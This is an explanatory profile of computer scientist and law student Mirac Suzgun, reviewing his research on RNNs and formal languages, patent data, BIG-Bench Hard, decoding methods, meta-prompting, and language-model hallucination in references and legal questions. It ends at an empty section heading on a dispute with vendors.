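# Mirac Suzgun: education, research career and present position

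## Who Suzgun is, and the Harvard years

Mirac Suzgun is a computer scientist and law student at Stanford University. He studies how far people can rely on language models, the programs behind chatbots, which learn to write and answer questions by predicting what comes next in large amounts of text. Studies he co-wrote found that language models invent court cases when people ask them about the law, and that they confuse what a person believes with what is true. Both findings come up often in debates on AI reliability. The invented cases are an example of hallucination, in which a model presents a false or unsupported statement as fact.

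He is studying for a JD/PhD, which combines the US professional law degree with a doctorate, in his case in computer science. His own Stanford Law School biography, *Mirac Suzgun*, lists his subjects as reasoning and hallucination in language models, socially useful applications of those models, and constitutional and administrative law. Much of this work relies on benchmarks, fixed sets of questions with known answers used to measure and compare models. He was already asking what a good score on such a test shows in his first papers, which he wrote as an undergraduate.

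Suzgun took a joint degree in mathematics and computer science at Harvard College, with a secondary field in Folklore & Mythology, according to his profile at Stanford's Regulation, Evaluation, and Governance Lab (RegLab), where he is a graduate fellow. He was publishing research by November 2018 and was still at the College a year later. The Harvard College Research Program and an undergraduate research fellowship from Harvard's Center for Research on Computation and Society supported the work. By July 2022 he was at Stanford.

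Three of the Harvard papers form a series on what neural networks can learn about artificial languages. Suzgun wrote all three as first author with Stuart Shieber of Harvard and Yonatan Belinkov, who worked at both Harvard and MIT. Sebastian Gehrmann, also at Harvard, commented on the first paper and co-wrote the other two. Suzgun later worked with Gehrmann on the benchmark BIG-Bench Hard and with Shieber on the software library string2string.

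### Counting

A formal language is a set of strings that obey an exact rule. The language aⁿbⁿ, for example, contains every string made of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, such as ab, aabb and aaabbb. Formal languages are good for testing neural networks because the researcher knows the right answer for every string and can always produce one longer than any in the training data. A network that has only memorised its examples will fail on the longer strings.

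The networks were recurrent neural networks (RNNs), which in 2018 were still standard in translation and speech recognition. An RNN reads a sequence one symbol at a time and keeps a list of numbers, the hidden state, as its only record of what it has read. At each step it computes a new hidden state from the old one and the incoming symbol. In a simple RNN, information from early symbols tends to fade, and so does the training signal. The Long Short-Term Memory network (LSTM) adds a separate memory cell, with gates that control what enters and leaves it. The cell's value can go up by a fixed amount on each a and down on each b, so it can serve as a counter.

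In *On Evaluating the Generalization of LSTM Models in Formal Languages* (2018), Suzgun, Belinkov and Shieber trained LSTMs on aⁿbⁿ, aⁿbⁿcⁿ and aⁿbⁿcⁿdⁿ. At each step, the network had to predict the set of symbols that could legally come next. For aabb, the correct predictions are "a or b", "a or b", "b" and "end of string". The network accepts a string only if every prediction is correct.

Suzgun and his co-authors objected to how earlier researchers had scored this kind of experiment. A common measure was the length of the shortest string that a fully trained network got wrong. A network that erred at length 7 would score very poorly, even if it then handled everything up to length 1,000. The team instead tested each network after every pass through 1,000 training strings, working upward from the shortest string until the network had made five errors, and recorded where the first and fifth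 occurred. They ran each setting ten times from different starting weights.

Networks whose training data leaned toward long strings seemed not to have learned aⁿbⁿcⁿdⁿ at all when judged by their first error. The fifth error showed that they had learned much of the language but failed on a few short strings that were rare in their training data. Training lengths drawn evenly from the whole range gave the best results overall. Adding hidden units (the numbers that make up the hidden state) made training faster and steadier but did not necessarily extend the range of lengths that a network could handle. One LSTM with 36 units, given a thousand a's and a thousand b's, predicted the end of the string three symbols too early.

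Training error was a poor guide to how far a network would generalise. Ten runs on aⁿbⁿcⁿ finished with similar error on the training data but made their first mistakes at different lengths.

### Brackets that counters cannot check

Dyck-1, the language of all properly balanced strings of one bracket type, such as (())(), is harder than aⁿbⁿ because the count can rise and fall any number of times, not just once. The rule is still simple: add one for each opening bracket, subtract one for each closing bracket, never go below zero, and finish at zero. In *LSTM Networks Can Perform Dynamic Counting* (2019), Suzgun, Gehrmann and colleagues asked whether LSTMs could learn this from examples. Gail Weiss and colleagues had argued in 2018 that LSTMs can in theory imitate a machine with several counters, but had tested only simpler languages in which each count rises once and then falls once.

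Suzgun and colleagues introduced shuffle languages to this line of research as tasks that require several counters at once. A Shuffle-2 string interleaves a balanced string of round brackets with one of square brackets, in any way that keeps each in order. Shuffle-6 does the same with six bracket types. Dyck-2 also uses round and square brackets, but the most recently opened bracket must close first.

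The string ([)] separates Shuffle-2 from Dyck-2:

| Symbol read | Round count | Square count | Stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ( | 1 | 0 | ( |
| [ | 1 | 1 | ( [ |
| ) | 0 | 1 | "[" is on top, so ")" does not match: reject |
| ] | 0 | 0 | |

Neither counter goes negative and both end at zero, so a machine with two counters accepts the string, which belongs to Shuffle-2 but not to Dyck-2. The counters record how many brackets of each type are open, but not the order in which they opened. A stack keeps the order by placing each opening bracket on top of the previous ones, and a closing bracket must match the one on top.

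The distinction also matters for human languages, which nest too, as when an "either … or" sits inside a "both … and". Noam Chomsky and Marcel-Paul Schützenberger proved that every context-free language, the class that covers this sort of nesting, can be built from a Dyck language by filtering it with a simpler (regular) language and relabelling the symbols. Two bracket types are enough, because any larger set can be written as a binary code in round and square brackets, though this makes the nesting deeper. A network that mastered Dyck-2 would therefore have the core of what context-free grammar requires.

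The experiment compared simple RNNs, LSTMs and gated recurrent units (GRUs), which resemble LSTMs but lack the separate memory cell. All had fewer than ten hidden units, to make memorising difficult. Training used 10,000 strings of up to 50 symbols (30,000 for Shuffle-6), and the harder test used 5,000 strings of 52 to 100 symbols. These are the median percentages of long strings that each type of network got entirely right, over ten runs:

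| Language | Simple RNN | GRU | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck-1 | 7.19 | 84.38 | 100 |
| Shuffle-2 | 2.75 | 93.12 | 99.35 |
| Shuffle-6 | 0.15 | 85.14 | 98.14 |
| Dyck-2 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

The LSTMs in the Dyck-1 row had three hidden units. In a further experiment, one unit was enough. Its value went up on "(" and down on ")". Two units were enough for Shuffle-2. When Suzgun and colleagues plotted the memory cells of an eight-unit LSTM trained on Shuffle-6, six of the cells tracked the current depth of the six bracket types, one cell per type.

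Every network failed on Dyck-2, where the median score was 0.20%. A single wrong prediction among a hundred makes the whole string count as wrong, so this score does not mean that the LSTMs were wrong about nearly every bracket. But the median on Shuffle-2 was 99.35%, and the difference is hard to explain away. For both languages, the researchers drew strings from the Dyck-2 grammar and used LSTMs with four hidden units. They changed only which predictions counted as correct. After "([", the Shuffle-2 network had to mark both closing brackets as possible, while the Dyck-2 network had to mark only "]".

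Natalia Skachkova and colleagues had earlier reported near-perfect LSTM scores on a different Dyck-2 task, filling in the last missing bracket of a string. Suzgun and colleagues reproduced the result with a perfect score, but pointed out that counting the unclosed brackets of each type is enough to get it. With one bracket missing, only one type has a count above zero, and that type is the answer however the brackets are nested. A perfect score is therefore no evidence that a network has learned to nest, and the network's memory cells also seemed to be doing some complicated form of counting.

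### Supplying the stack

An LSTM has no built-in stack, so Suzgun, Gehrmann and colleagues (2019) added stack-like memory to recurrent networks in *Memory-Augmented Recurrent Neural Networks Can Learn Generalized Dyck Languages*. They built three models: a simple RNN with a stack (Stack-RNN), an LSTM with a stack (Stack-LSTM), and a "Baby Neural Turing Machine" (Baby-NTM), which has a fixed-size memory that it can rotate as well as push and pop.

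The obstacle is training. Neural networks learn by small adjustments, each of which needs to change the error slightly, and an ordinary stack allows no small changes, because an item is either on it or off it. The solution is to do a bit of both. At each step the Stack-RNN combines the top of the stack with its hidden state and reads the next symbol. It then produces its prediction, a new value to store, and two weights, *push* and *pop*, that add up to one. The new stack is a blend of the two possible outcomes:

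```
new top     = push × (new value)        + pop × (old second entry)
new entry i = push × (old entry i − 1)  + pop × (old entry i + 1)
```

When *push* is close to one, this behaves like an ordinary push, and when *pop* is close to one, it behaves like an ordinary pop. Both can also take intermediate values during training. Given ([)], a trained network stores one value for "(" and a different one for "[". After the second symbol, the value for "[" is on top of the stack, so only "]" is a valid closing bracket and the ")" that follows counts as an error.

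The networks had eight hidden units and one number per stack entry. They were trained on 5,000 Dyck-2 strings of up to 50 symbols and tested on 5,000 strings of 52 to 100 symbols. Plain LSTMs averaged 1.39% accuracy on the test strings, and the best of ten runs reached 4.10%. The basic Stack-RNN averaged 99.99% and was perfect in eight of ten runs. Basic Stack-LSTMs averaged 87.51% and Baby-NTMs 68.73%, but both had medians above 98% because only a few runs went badly.

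Harder languages required networks with more capacity. With six bracket types, no network scored above 60.38% until the researchers raised the number of hidden units to 12 and let each memory entry hold five numbers. The basic versions of all three designs then averaged more than 98%. The networks often learned strings in which the second half mirrors the first in different letters, but they succeeded in only 3 of 90 trials when both halves used the same letters, as in ordinary palindromes. Five-number entries fixed that problem too.

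Because each memory entry was a single number, the researchers could watch the mechanism work. One Baby-NTM used a different memory operation for each of the two opening brackets and a single pop for both closing ones. It also kept a value of about 0.45 at the bottom to mark an empty stack. The researchers had not programmed in this behavior, which is more or less that of a pushdown automaton, the textbook machine for context-free languages.

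Suzgun and colleagues described this as the first demonstration of neural networks learning Dyck languages with more than one bracket type. Their results suggest that the new architecture deserves less credit than the demonstration. They also trained a stack network that Armand Joulin and Tomas Mikolov had designed in 2015 but not tried on Dyck languages, and it averaged 70% on Dyck-2, with a median of 100%. On six bracket types it reached 99.70%, against 99.85% for the new Stack-RNN. An appendix shows that the two designs are almost equivalent.

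In *Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages*, Butoi, Khalighinejad and colleagues (2024) cite all three Harvard papers among those that train networks to predict the set of legal next symbols. They object that this is only a stand-in for the task formal language theory is concerned with, which is to take a string and answer yes or no. The objection applies to the Harvard experiments, whose test sets contained only valid strings. Butoi and colleagues trained networks directly on the yes-or-no question, using invalid strings that often differed from valid ones by an edit or two, and tried next-symbol prediction as an additional task. Across 18 languages, the additional task helped in some cases (a simple RNN could not learn one of the languages without it), but not consistently.

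They also tested the transformer, the architecture that displaced RNNs and underlies modern language models, and it usually did worse than the RNN and the LSTM. On Dyck-2 strings nested at most three deep, with test strings of up to 500 symbols, transformers averaged 70% accuracy, LSTMs 91% and simple RNNs 95%. The LSTM's result is consistent with its failure in 2019, because a limit on depth leaves a fixed number of situations to remember, and a network can handle those without a stack.

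### The patent dataset

In the last of the Harvard projects, Suzgun turned from artificial languages to legal documents. The resulting paper, *The Harvard USPTO Patent Dataset* (2022), was written with Shieber, Luke Melas-Kyriazi, Suproteem Sarkar and Scott Duke Kominers. All five were at Harvard when the project began, but by the time the paper was published, Suzgun had moved to Stanford and Melas-Kyriazi to Oxford. They and their colleagues presented it as a spotlight poster at NeurIPS 2023, a leading machine-learning conference.

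The dataset contains 4,518,263 applications for utility patents, the ordinary kind, which covers inventions. They were filed in English at the US Patent and Trademark Office between 2004 and 2018. Each has 34 fields, including the abstract, the full description, the filing date, the examiner and the claims, which set out what the patent would protect. The dataset includes both successful and failed applications, with the text as inventors submitted it, so researchers can study applications as they were before the office ruled on them. Earlier collections for language research held granted patents in their final wording.

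That question required a legal definition of rejection, because US patent law has no absolute rejection. Even after a "final rejection", an applicant can respond and reopen the case. Suzgun and colleagues therefore labelled an application as rejected only if the patent office had turned it down at some stage and the applicant had then abandoned it. They put pending applications in a separate category.

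They then trained models to predict acceptance from the abstract or the claims, a task new to language research. On test sets split evenly between accepted and rejected applications, where guessing gives 50%, the best accuracy for a model trained on a single technical field was 63.96%, for data-processing patents. That model used naive Bayes, an old method that looks at which words occur and ignores their order. BERT, a far more elaborate language model, did no better, and the researchers suspected that it too was using little beyond individual words. Accuracy was also limited because the law requires an invention to be new and non-obvious compared with what already exists, and the models were given only the application.

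The models were much better at sorting applications by subject. Using the claims, the best model picked the right category out of 637 in 63% of cases and included it in its top five guesses in 90%. Suzgun and his coauthors thought such tools could take over routine work in patent offices, such as routing applications to examiners, and might help with the search for earlier inventions. They also used the filing dates to study change over time. Models trained on applications from 2011 to 2013 were mostly less accurate on those from other years, and accuracy fell faster in semiconductors and wireless communication than in medical diagnosis and surgery. They proposed using the data to examine how *Alice Corp. v. CLS Bank International*, a 2014 Supreme Court decision, affected software patents.

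## The Stanford doctorate and research with Google and Microsoft

Suzgun's doctoral adviser is Dan Jurafsky, a linguist and computer scientist, according to Stanford RegLab. In his biography for a Stanford Law School conference, Suzgun names James Zou as co-adviser. Neither profile gives a start date, but he had probably begun by May 2022, when he and Jurafsky published their first paper together.

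Suzgun worked on *Language Models are Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoners* (Shi, Suzgun and colleagues, 2022) during an internship at Google Research, according to a footnote in the paper. He and Adam Tauman Kalai did the work for *Meta-Prompting* (2024) at Microsoft Research New England, according to a footnote that does not give Suzgun's role. Kalai had moved to OpenAI by the time the paper came out.

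Suzgun published three papers with Google researchers in October 2022, all co-written by Jason Wei and Denny Zhou. Earlier that year, Wei was first author and Zhou last author on the paper that named chain-of-thought prompting. That technique is central to BIG-Bench Hard, the only one of Suzgun's three papers on which he was first author.

### BIG-Bench Hard

BIG-Bench is a collection of more than 200 language tasks created by over 400 researchers, including Suzgun. In the original evaluation, the best model beat the average human rater on 65% of the tasks. In *Challenging BIG-Bench Tasks and Whether Chain-of-Thought Can Solve Them*, Suzgun, Scales and colleagues (2022) examined whether the remaining tasks were beyond the models of the day.

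They chose their tasks by elimination. *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (Schaeffer, Pistunova and colleagues, 2023) lists the rules they used. They dropped tasks with more than three subtasks, tasks with fewer than 103 examples (three for the prompt and at least 100 for testing), tasks without a human score, and tasks that couldn't be graded by multiple choice or exact match. Then they dropped every task on which the best reported model had already beaten the average human rater. This left 23 tasks, on subjects including sarcasm, dates, film recommendations and the order of adjectives. One of them, closing a sequence of brackets correctly, was a problem Suzgun already knew from Harvard.

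A prompt is the text that a user gives a language model. The BIG-Bench evaluators had put a few solved examples in the prompt, each with a question and its answer, followed by the question to solve. Chain-of-thought prompting adds the working to each example. The model continues the pattern and writes out its own working before it answers. Suzgun and colleagues wrote three such examples for each task. One of the tasks asks for the value of logical expressions such as `not ((not not True))`, and the working goes from the inside out:

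```
not not True  =  not (not True)  =  not False  =  True
not (True)    =  False
```

The answer is False. A model that has to answer immediately must reach the answer in a single prediction. If it writes out its working, it can take one easy step at a time, because each line becomes part of the text from which it predicts the next.

With these prompts, PaLM, Google's largest language model at the time, outscored the average human rater on 10 of the 23 tasks. Codex, an OpenAI model trained heavily on computer code, did so on 17. Suzgun and colleagues concluded that testing with the earlier question-and-answer prompts had substantially understated the models' abilities. On several tasks, larger models did better than smaller ones only when the prompts included step-by-step working.

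Schaeffer and colleagues replotted the data and found that Codex's high average came from large improvements on algorithmic tasks like the one above. On tasks closer to ordinary language, its gains were mediocre, and it sometimes got worse.

Schaeffer and colleagues also found mistakes in the worked examples for at least three tasks. One example miscopied −41 × −3 as −61 × −3 but still gave 123, the correct answer to the original multiplication. Suzgun's team confirmed the errors and accepted the corrections. Schaeffer's group then deliberately wrote examples with invalid reasoning. Their Boolean example removed a "not" on the grounds that English does not permit multiple negatives, yet still reached the correct answer. On average, Codex did nearly as well with invalid reasoning as with valid reasoning, and better than with no reasoning in the examples.

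This result casts some doubt on the idea that the model picks up valid logic from its examples. It is weaker evidence about the reasoning that Codex itself produced, because the experiment altered only the examples and graded only the final answers. Schaeffer and colleagues also tested just one model because their resources were limited. The scores against human raters are still valid, but they don't explain why the method works.

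BIG-Bench Hard is now mostly of historical interest. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025) reports that by early 2025 the best models scored above 90% and developers had stopped including the benchmark in their reports. It also describes weaknesses present from the start. Eight of the 23 tasks had only two possible answers, so guessing would get half the questions in those tasks right. In the task on geometric shapes, a drawing with three line commands was always a triangle.

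Kazemi and colleagues, who included Yi Tay and Quoc Le from the original team, replaced each task with a harder one of the same kind. For the Boolean task they first tried longer expressions, but the model they were testing against did just as well, because it wrote a line of Python that evaluated the whole expression. To prevent this, they replaced some of the Trues and Falses with sentences like "The capital of Canada is Ottawa". In the new bracket task, the model gets a worked solution and must find the first mistake.

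On the new benchmark, the best general-purpose model of early 2025 scored 9.8% and the best reasoning model, OpenAI's o3-mini, scored 44.8%. These are harmonic means, which fall sharply when a few task scores are very low; the ordinary averages were 23.9% and 54.2%. Reasoning models gained most on counting, planning and arithmetic, and least on humour, sarcasm and causation. Those models are now several generations old, but the benchmark is still in use. *Training Specialist Models without Reasoning Trajectories for Domain Expert Distillation* (2026) uses it to test whether reasoning skills learned in one field carry over to others.

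Suzgun was second of twelve authors on Shi and colleagues' multilingual paper. They had 250 school maths problems translated into ten languages and found that PaLM, reasoning in English, could solve at least 44% of them in every language, including Swahili, which made up 0.005% of its training text. Suzgun was also 14th of 35 authors on *Scaling Instruction-Finetuned Language Models* (Chung, Hou and colleagues, 2022), a study of further training on tasks phrased as instructions.

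### Choosing among candidates

In the same period, Suzgun worked with Jurafsky on getting better text out of a language model without retraining it. A language model gives a probability to every possible next word, and a decoding method then picks one. Always picking the most likely word tends to produce repetitive text. Picking at random, in proportion to the probabilities, gives more variety but lower quality.

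Suzgun, Melas-Kyriazi and Jurafsky (2022), in *Follow the Wisdom of the Crowd*, built on an older family of methods called minimum Bayes risk decoding. The model writes several complete candidates, and the method keeps the one that is most similar, on average, to the rest. With N candidates and a function u that measures the similarity of two texts:

```
score(y) = (1 / (N − 1)) × Σ u(y, y′)     summed over the other candidates y′
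output   = the candidate with the highest score
```

The name comes from decision theory. Ideally, one would pick the text with the smallest expected distance from what people would have written. Because those human texts aren't available, the method uses the other candidates in their place.

Suppose a model produces three one-line summaries of a court report:

- A: "The court rejected the appeal"
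- B: "The judge rejected the appeal"
- C: "The judge allowed the claim"

Take u to be the share of the five words that two sentences have in common, counting "the" twice:

| Candidate | Similarity to A | Similarity to B | Similarity to C | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.8 | – | 0.6 | **0.7** |
| C | 0.4 | 0.6 | – | 0.5 |

The method picks B, even if the model gave A a higher probability. If u is 1 for identical texts and 0 for all others, the method becomes a majority vote. Suzgun and his co-authors showed that several existing techniques, including majority voting, are special cases of the method.

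They reported gains of 3 to 7 points on ROUGE and BLEU across summarisation, translation, style transfer and turning data into prose, with the best results to date on two standard test sets. ROUGE and BLEU measure how many words and phrases a text shares with a human-written one, so they are only a rough guide to quality and a poor guide to factual accuracy. If most of the candidates contain the same mistake, the method picks one that contains it. The method also takes more computation than ordinary generation, because the model has to write every candidate and the candidates then have to be compared.

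*Prompt-and-Rerank* (2022), an earlier paper by the same three researchers, also had a model write several candidates, in this case versions of a text in another style, and then chose between them. It ranked them by closeness to the original meaning, strength of the new style and fluency. Small models using this method matched much larger ones with about a hundredth of the computing power and memory. With Jurafsky and Shieber, Suzgun also released *string2string* (2023), a free Python library of algorithms for aligning, comparing and searching sequences of text, which are useful in biology as well as language research. A successor that runs in the browser, *string2string Studio*, followed in August 2026.

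### Catching invented references

Suzgun's first papers on hallucination date from 2023. For one of them, *When Do Pre-Training Biases Propagate to Downstream Tasks?* (Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues, 2023), he, Jurafsky and five other researchers studied how models associate names with nationalities. They found that these associations could appear in news summaries as false claims about people. Changes to the training reduced the overall number of hallucinations but did not change the kinds of bias in them.

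The second study, *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?* (Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023), was about references to books and papers that do not exist. Suzgun was second of four authors, with Ayush Agrawal and Lester Mackey of Microsoft Research and Kalai, who did the work there. They compared these invented references with the fruit fly in biology, because they are common and easy to recognise, and therefore useful for studying a larger problem. They asked whether a model could identify references it had invented without using a search engine or library catalogue.

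They asked the model directly whether each reference existed, ten times per title, and counted the yeses, but a plausible title tends to get a yes. Their alternative came from police interviewing, where detectives question witnesses separately and ask open questions because invented stories are less likely to match in detail. They asked the model three times, in separate sessions, who had written the work, and then had it estimate how much the author lists overlapped.

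Their running example is the title "Communication Complexity and Applications: A Survey". The model answered that the paper existed, but when asked for its authors, it listed Ran Gelles, Ankur Moitra and Amit Sahai in one session and Anup Rao and Amir Yehudayoff in another. The two lists share no names, which suggests that the model has no memory of any such paper. The reasoning resembles that of minimum Bayes risk decoding, which also uses agreement between several outputs of one model as evidence, but the aim here is to decide whether to trust the model at all.

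To test the idea, Agrawal and colleagues drew 200 topics at random from a standard classification of computer science and had each of six models suggest five titles per topic. They counted a title as real if a Bing search for the exact words found anything. Four computer scientists checked a sample of 100 titles by hand, and each agreed with Bing on at least 99. The share of invented titles was high for every model:

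| Model | Invented titles |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 46.8% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 59.6% |
| Llama 2, 70 billion parameters | 66.2% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 68.3% |
| GPT-3 | 73.6% |
| Llama 2, 13 billion | 76.7% |

These are 2023 models working from memory, and the figures say little about a current system that can search.

The researchers measured detection by the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen real title gets a higher score than an invented one. A value of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect. On GPT-4, the strongest model, the question about authors scored 0.878, no better than the best of three ways of asking directly, which scored 0.887. The question about authors did better than direct questions on ChatGPT and the largest Llama, but neither kind worked well on the two smaller Llamas. Combining both kinds of question gave the best results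 for every model.

The test will pass a made-up title that is close enough to a famous one. GPT-4 generated the title of a nonexistent book, *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making*, and all three times it named Hillier and Lieberman, who wrote the real *Introduction to Operations Research*. The test can also reject a real paper if the model can produce its title but not its authors' names.

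Agrawal and colleagues suggested that hallucination is partly a problem of how models generate text, since the same model often had enough information to identify what it had made up. That seems right for GPT-4 but much less so for the small models. They did not offer the method as a practical tool, since it was "impractically expensive" and an index of publications is a better way to check whether a paper exists. They had also tested only computer science, and without access to the training data they could not be sure what any model had been trained on.

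### One model as conductor and experts

Meta-prompting, Suzgun's other project with Kalai, also relies on asking the same model several times with a clean slate. One copy of the model acts as a conductor. It receives the user's question along with a fixed set of instructions, the same for every kind of task, and then works in rounds:

1. The conductor either gives a final answer or writes instructions for an "expert" of its own choosing, such as a mathematician or a poetry critic.
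2. The expert, which is the same model again, sees only those instructions and replies.
3. The program adds the reply to the conductor's record, and the next round begins. The instructions ask the conductor to finish within 15 rounds.

The experts have no memory and cannot communicate with each other. Suzgun and Kalai considered this the main advantage over multi-persona prompting, an earlier method in which a model plays several characters in one continuous conversation. Language models tend to stick to their mistakes, but an expert that has not seen the earlier attempt is not influenced by it. Suzgun and Kalai called this quality "fresh eyes".

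One of their tests was the Game of 24, where the player combines four numbers to make 24. For 6, 11, 12 and 13, a solution is 6 × (13 − 11) + 12. In a typical run, one expert proposed an answer and a second found it wrong. The conductor then asked for a Python program to search for a solution. Another expert corrected the program and ran it, and a mathematician checked the result.

Suzgun and Kalai ran GPT-4 on eight tasks, three of them from BIG-Bench Hard. These are the percentages correct for four of the tasks and the average for all eight. "Step by step" means simply adding "Let's think step by step" to the question:

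| Task | Plain question | Step by step | Multi-persona | Meta-prompting, no Python | Meta-prompting with Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 3.0 | 11.0 | 25.0 | 11.0 | 67.0 |
| Checkmate in one move | 36.4 | 32.8 | 17.2 | 57.2 | 57.2 |
| Shakespearean sonnets | 62.0 | 71.2 | 73.2 | 77.6 | 79.6 |
| Geometric shapes | 56.8 | 69.2 | 57.6 | 58.4 | 59.2 |
| Average, all eight | 54.8 | 59.1 | 57.7 | 61.4 | 72.9 |

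Meta-prompting scored 18.1 points higher than asking the plain question (17.1% in the abstract). Running Python code accounts for 11.5 of those points, and the conductor and its experts for the other 6.6. None of the rival methods had a Python interpreter, so their scores are not directly comparable with the 72.9%. Without code, meta-prompting beat "Let's think step by step" by only 2.3 points on average, and did no better on the Game of 24. The strongest evidence that the experts themselves help comes from chess, where accuracy rose by more than 20 points and Python made no difference.

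With the method, GPT-4 also reported more often that it had found no solution. In 100 Games of 24, it did so 9 times with Python and 15 times without, compared with twice under a plain prompt. Every game had a solution, so these were still failures, but Suzgun and Kalai thought that reporting no solution was arguably better than giving a wrong answer. The drawback was a long series of model calls that had to run one after another. GPT-3.5 gained little from the method, perhaps because it was worse at playing roles and at keeping track of a long record.

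## Law school and research on AI in law

By April 2024, Suzgun was pursuing a law degree alongside his doctorate. In his Stanford Law School conference biography, he names AI governance and regulatory policy among his legal interests, as well as constitutional and administrative law. He also says he works closely with Daniel E. Ho, a professor of law and political science who directs Stanford RegLab. Suzgun's RegLab fellowship covers legal hallucinations and racially restrictive clauses in property deeds. Ho is the last author of four works that Suzgun co-wrote in 2024 and 2025.

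His main collaborators there were Varun Magesh and Faiz Surani, both research fellows at the lab, and Matthew Dahl, who was studying law and political science at Yale.

### What chatbots knew about case law

In 2023 a Manhattan lawyer faced sanctions for filing a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. Nobody knew how common such errors were. Suzgun was third of four authors on *Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl, Magesh and colleagues, 2024), which tried to measure their frequency. The team drew 5,000 cases from each of three levels of the US federal courts: the Supreme Court, the appeals courts and the district courts, where most cases begin. They put more than 800,000 queries to four language models, which had no outside sources to consult.

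There were 14 kinds of question. The easiest were whether a case existed, which court had decided it, how to cite it and who had written the opinion. Harder ones included requests for a quotation and whether the court had affirmed or reversed the decision below. The hardest were about the facts of the case, its central holding (the legal rule it stands for) or whether it agreed with another case.

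For nine of the 14, the researchers could check the answers against legal databases. For the other five, they asked each question twice, with the model set to vary its output, and had GPT-4 look for contradictions, which show that at least one answer is wrong. The method resembles the one in Suzgun's study of invented references, but it gives only a minimum error rate because it misses any mistake the model makes both times.

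GPT-4 hallucinated on 58% of the questions with database answers and Llama 2 on 88%, with GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 in between. (The group's next paper gives the top of the range as 82%.) These are some of GPT-4's rates, in percent:

| Question | Supreme Court | Appeals courts | District courts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which court decided the case? | 0 | 49.1 | 83.1 |
| Who wrote the majority opinion? | 79.9 | 96.2 | 92.1 |
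| Name a case that the opinion cites | 82.8 | 95.8 | 92.8 |
| What is the citation? | 68.9 | 46.8 | 27.0 |
| What is the central holding? (minimum) | 60 | 83 | 77 |

The zero is less impressive because the prompt included the citation, and *U.S. Reports* contains only Supreme Court cases, so the citation was enough to identify the court. For a lower court, the model had to choose among 13 appeals courts or 94 district courts.

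The models generally did worse on cases from lower courts, although GPT-4 did better on those cases when giving citations. They did best on famous cases and worst on the Supreme Court's oldest and newest decisions. When asked whether the Supreme Court had affirmed or reversed, GPT-4 was wrong 45% of the time, which is close to chance. Dahl and colleagues concluded that the risk was greatest for people without a lawyer, who had the most to gain from free legal help.

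Some of the rates depend heavily on how the researchers worded the prompt. When they asked GPT-3.5 for a quotation from an appeals court case, its hallucination rate was zero without examples and 100% with three solved examples in the prompt. The researchers counted a refusal to answer as a non-hallucination, so GPT-3.5 most likely declined to quote anything until it was given examples.

They also tested what happens when the question itself is wrong, as it often is when someone is new to an area of law. They asked about dissents by judges who had not dissented, and for the year in which the Supreme Court had overruled a case that it had never overruled. A model passed if it did not supply the requested information. These are the percentages of questions on which each model went along with the false premise:

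| False premise | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dissent in a Supreme Court case | 69.1 | 33.8 | 99.0 | 0 |
| Dissent in an appeals court case | 84.2 | 40.8 | 98.3 | 2.1 |
| Overruling of a Supreme Court case | 53.1 | 82.1 | 100 | 2.7 |

Llama 2 did well because it often replied that the case or judge did not exist, which the scoring counted as rejecting the premise. These replies were wrong, since all of the cases and judges were real. When the researchers asked directly whether cases existed, with examples in the prompt, Llama 2 answered that none of them did.

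Users also could not rely on a model's confidence, which the researchers estimated by sampling ten more answers and counting how many matched the first. All four models were overconfident. GPT-4 made the fewest errors, but its confidence matched its accuracy less closely than GPT-3.5's or PaLM 2's did.

### Research tools built for lawyers

By then, legal publishers were selling AI tools that they said avoided the problem through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A RAG system searches a database for documents relevant to the question and adds them to the prompt, so that the model can base its answer on them. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and an executive at Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, said that RAG reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero".

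Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested these claims in *Hallucination-Free?*, which later appeared in the *Journal of Empirical Legal Studies*. Suzgun was the fourth of six authors. The researchers wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them publicly before the tests, so that they could not pick questions the tools were known to fail. Eighty were general research questions, including some from bar exam preparation, and 70 depended on a particular jurisdiction or a recent change in the law. Another 30 were about simple facts, and 22 contained a false premise. The researchers pasted each question into the products by hand and graded the answers themselves. Another grader, who had not seen the first grades, agreed with 85% of them on a sample of 48.

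Magesh and colleagues counted an answer as a hallucination if it was incorrect or "misgrounded", meaning that it cited a source that did not support it, even if the source was real. For example, if a lawyer asks whether the Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage, "No" is incorrect. "Yes", with a citation to *Obergefell v. Hodges*, is accurate, but "Yes", with a citation to *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning, is misgrounded. They classed refusals, and correct answers without sources, as incomplete.

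| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | about 20% | 62% | 17% |

All three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4 did without a database, but Ask Practical Law AI's rate was low because it seldom answered. When only direct answers are counted, it hallucinated about as often as GPT-4 and more than twice as often as Lexis+ AI, according to the first version of the paper, quoted in LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024).

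The tools could link to a real case and still give a wrong answer. When asked for notable opinions by a fictional judge, Luther A. Wilgarten, Lexis+ AI offered a real case by another judge. Westlaw's tool generated the claim that the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed the US Supreme Court on a question of federal law, which is impossible. Faulty reasoning contributed to 61% of Westlaw's hallucinations, often when the search had found relevant documents. For Lexis+ AI, the most common problem was the search, which contributed to 47% of its hallucinations. Westlaw's answers were also the longest, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI, which left more room for mistakes.

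False premises caused fewer problems than in the earlier study. Lexis+ AI, Westlaw and even GPT-4 often corrected them, though 22 questions are too few to conclude much about the difference.

### The dispute with the vendors

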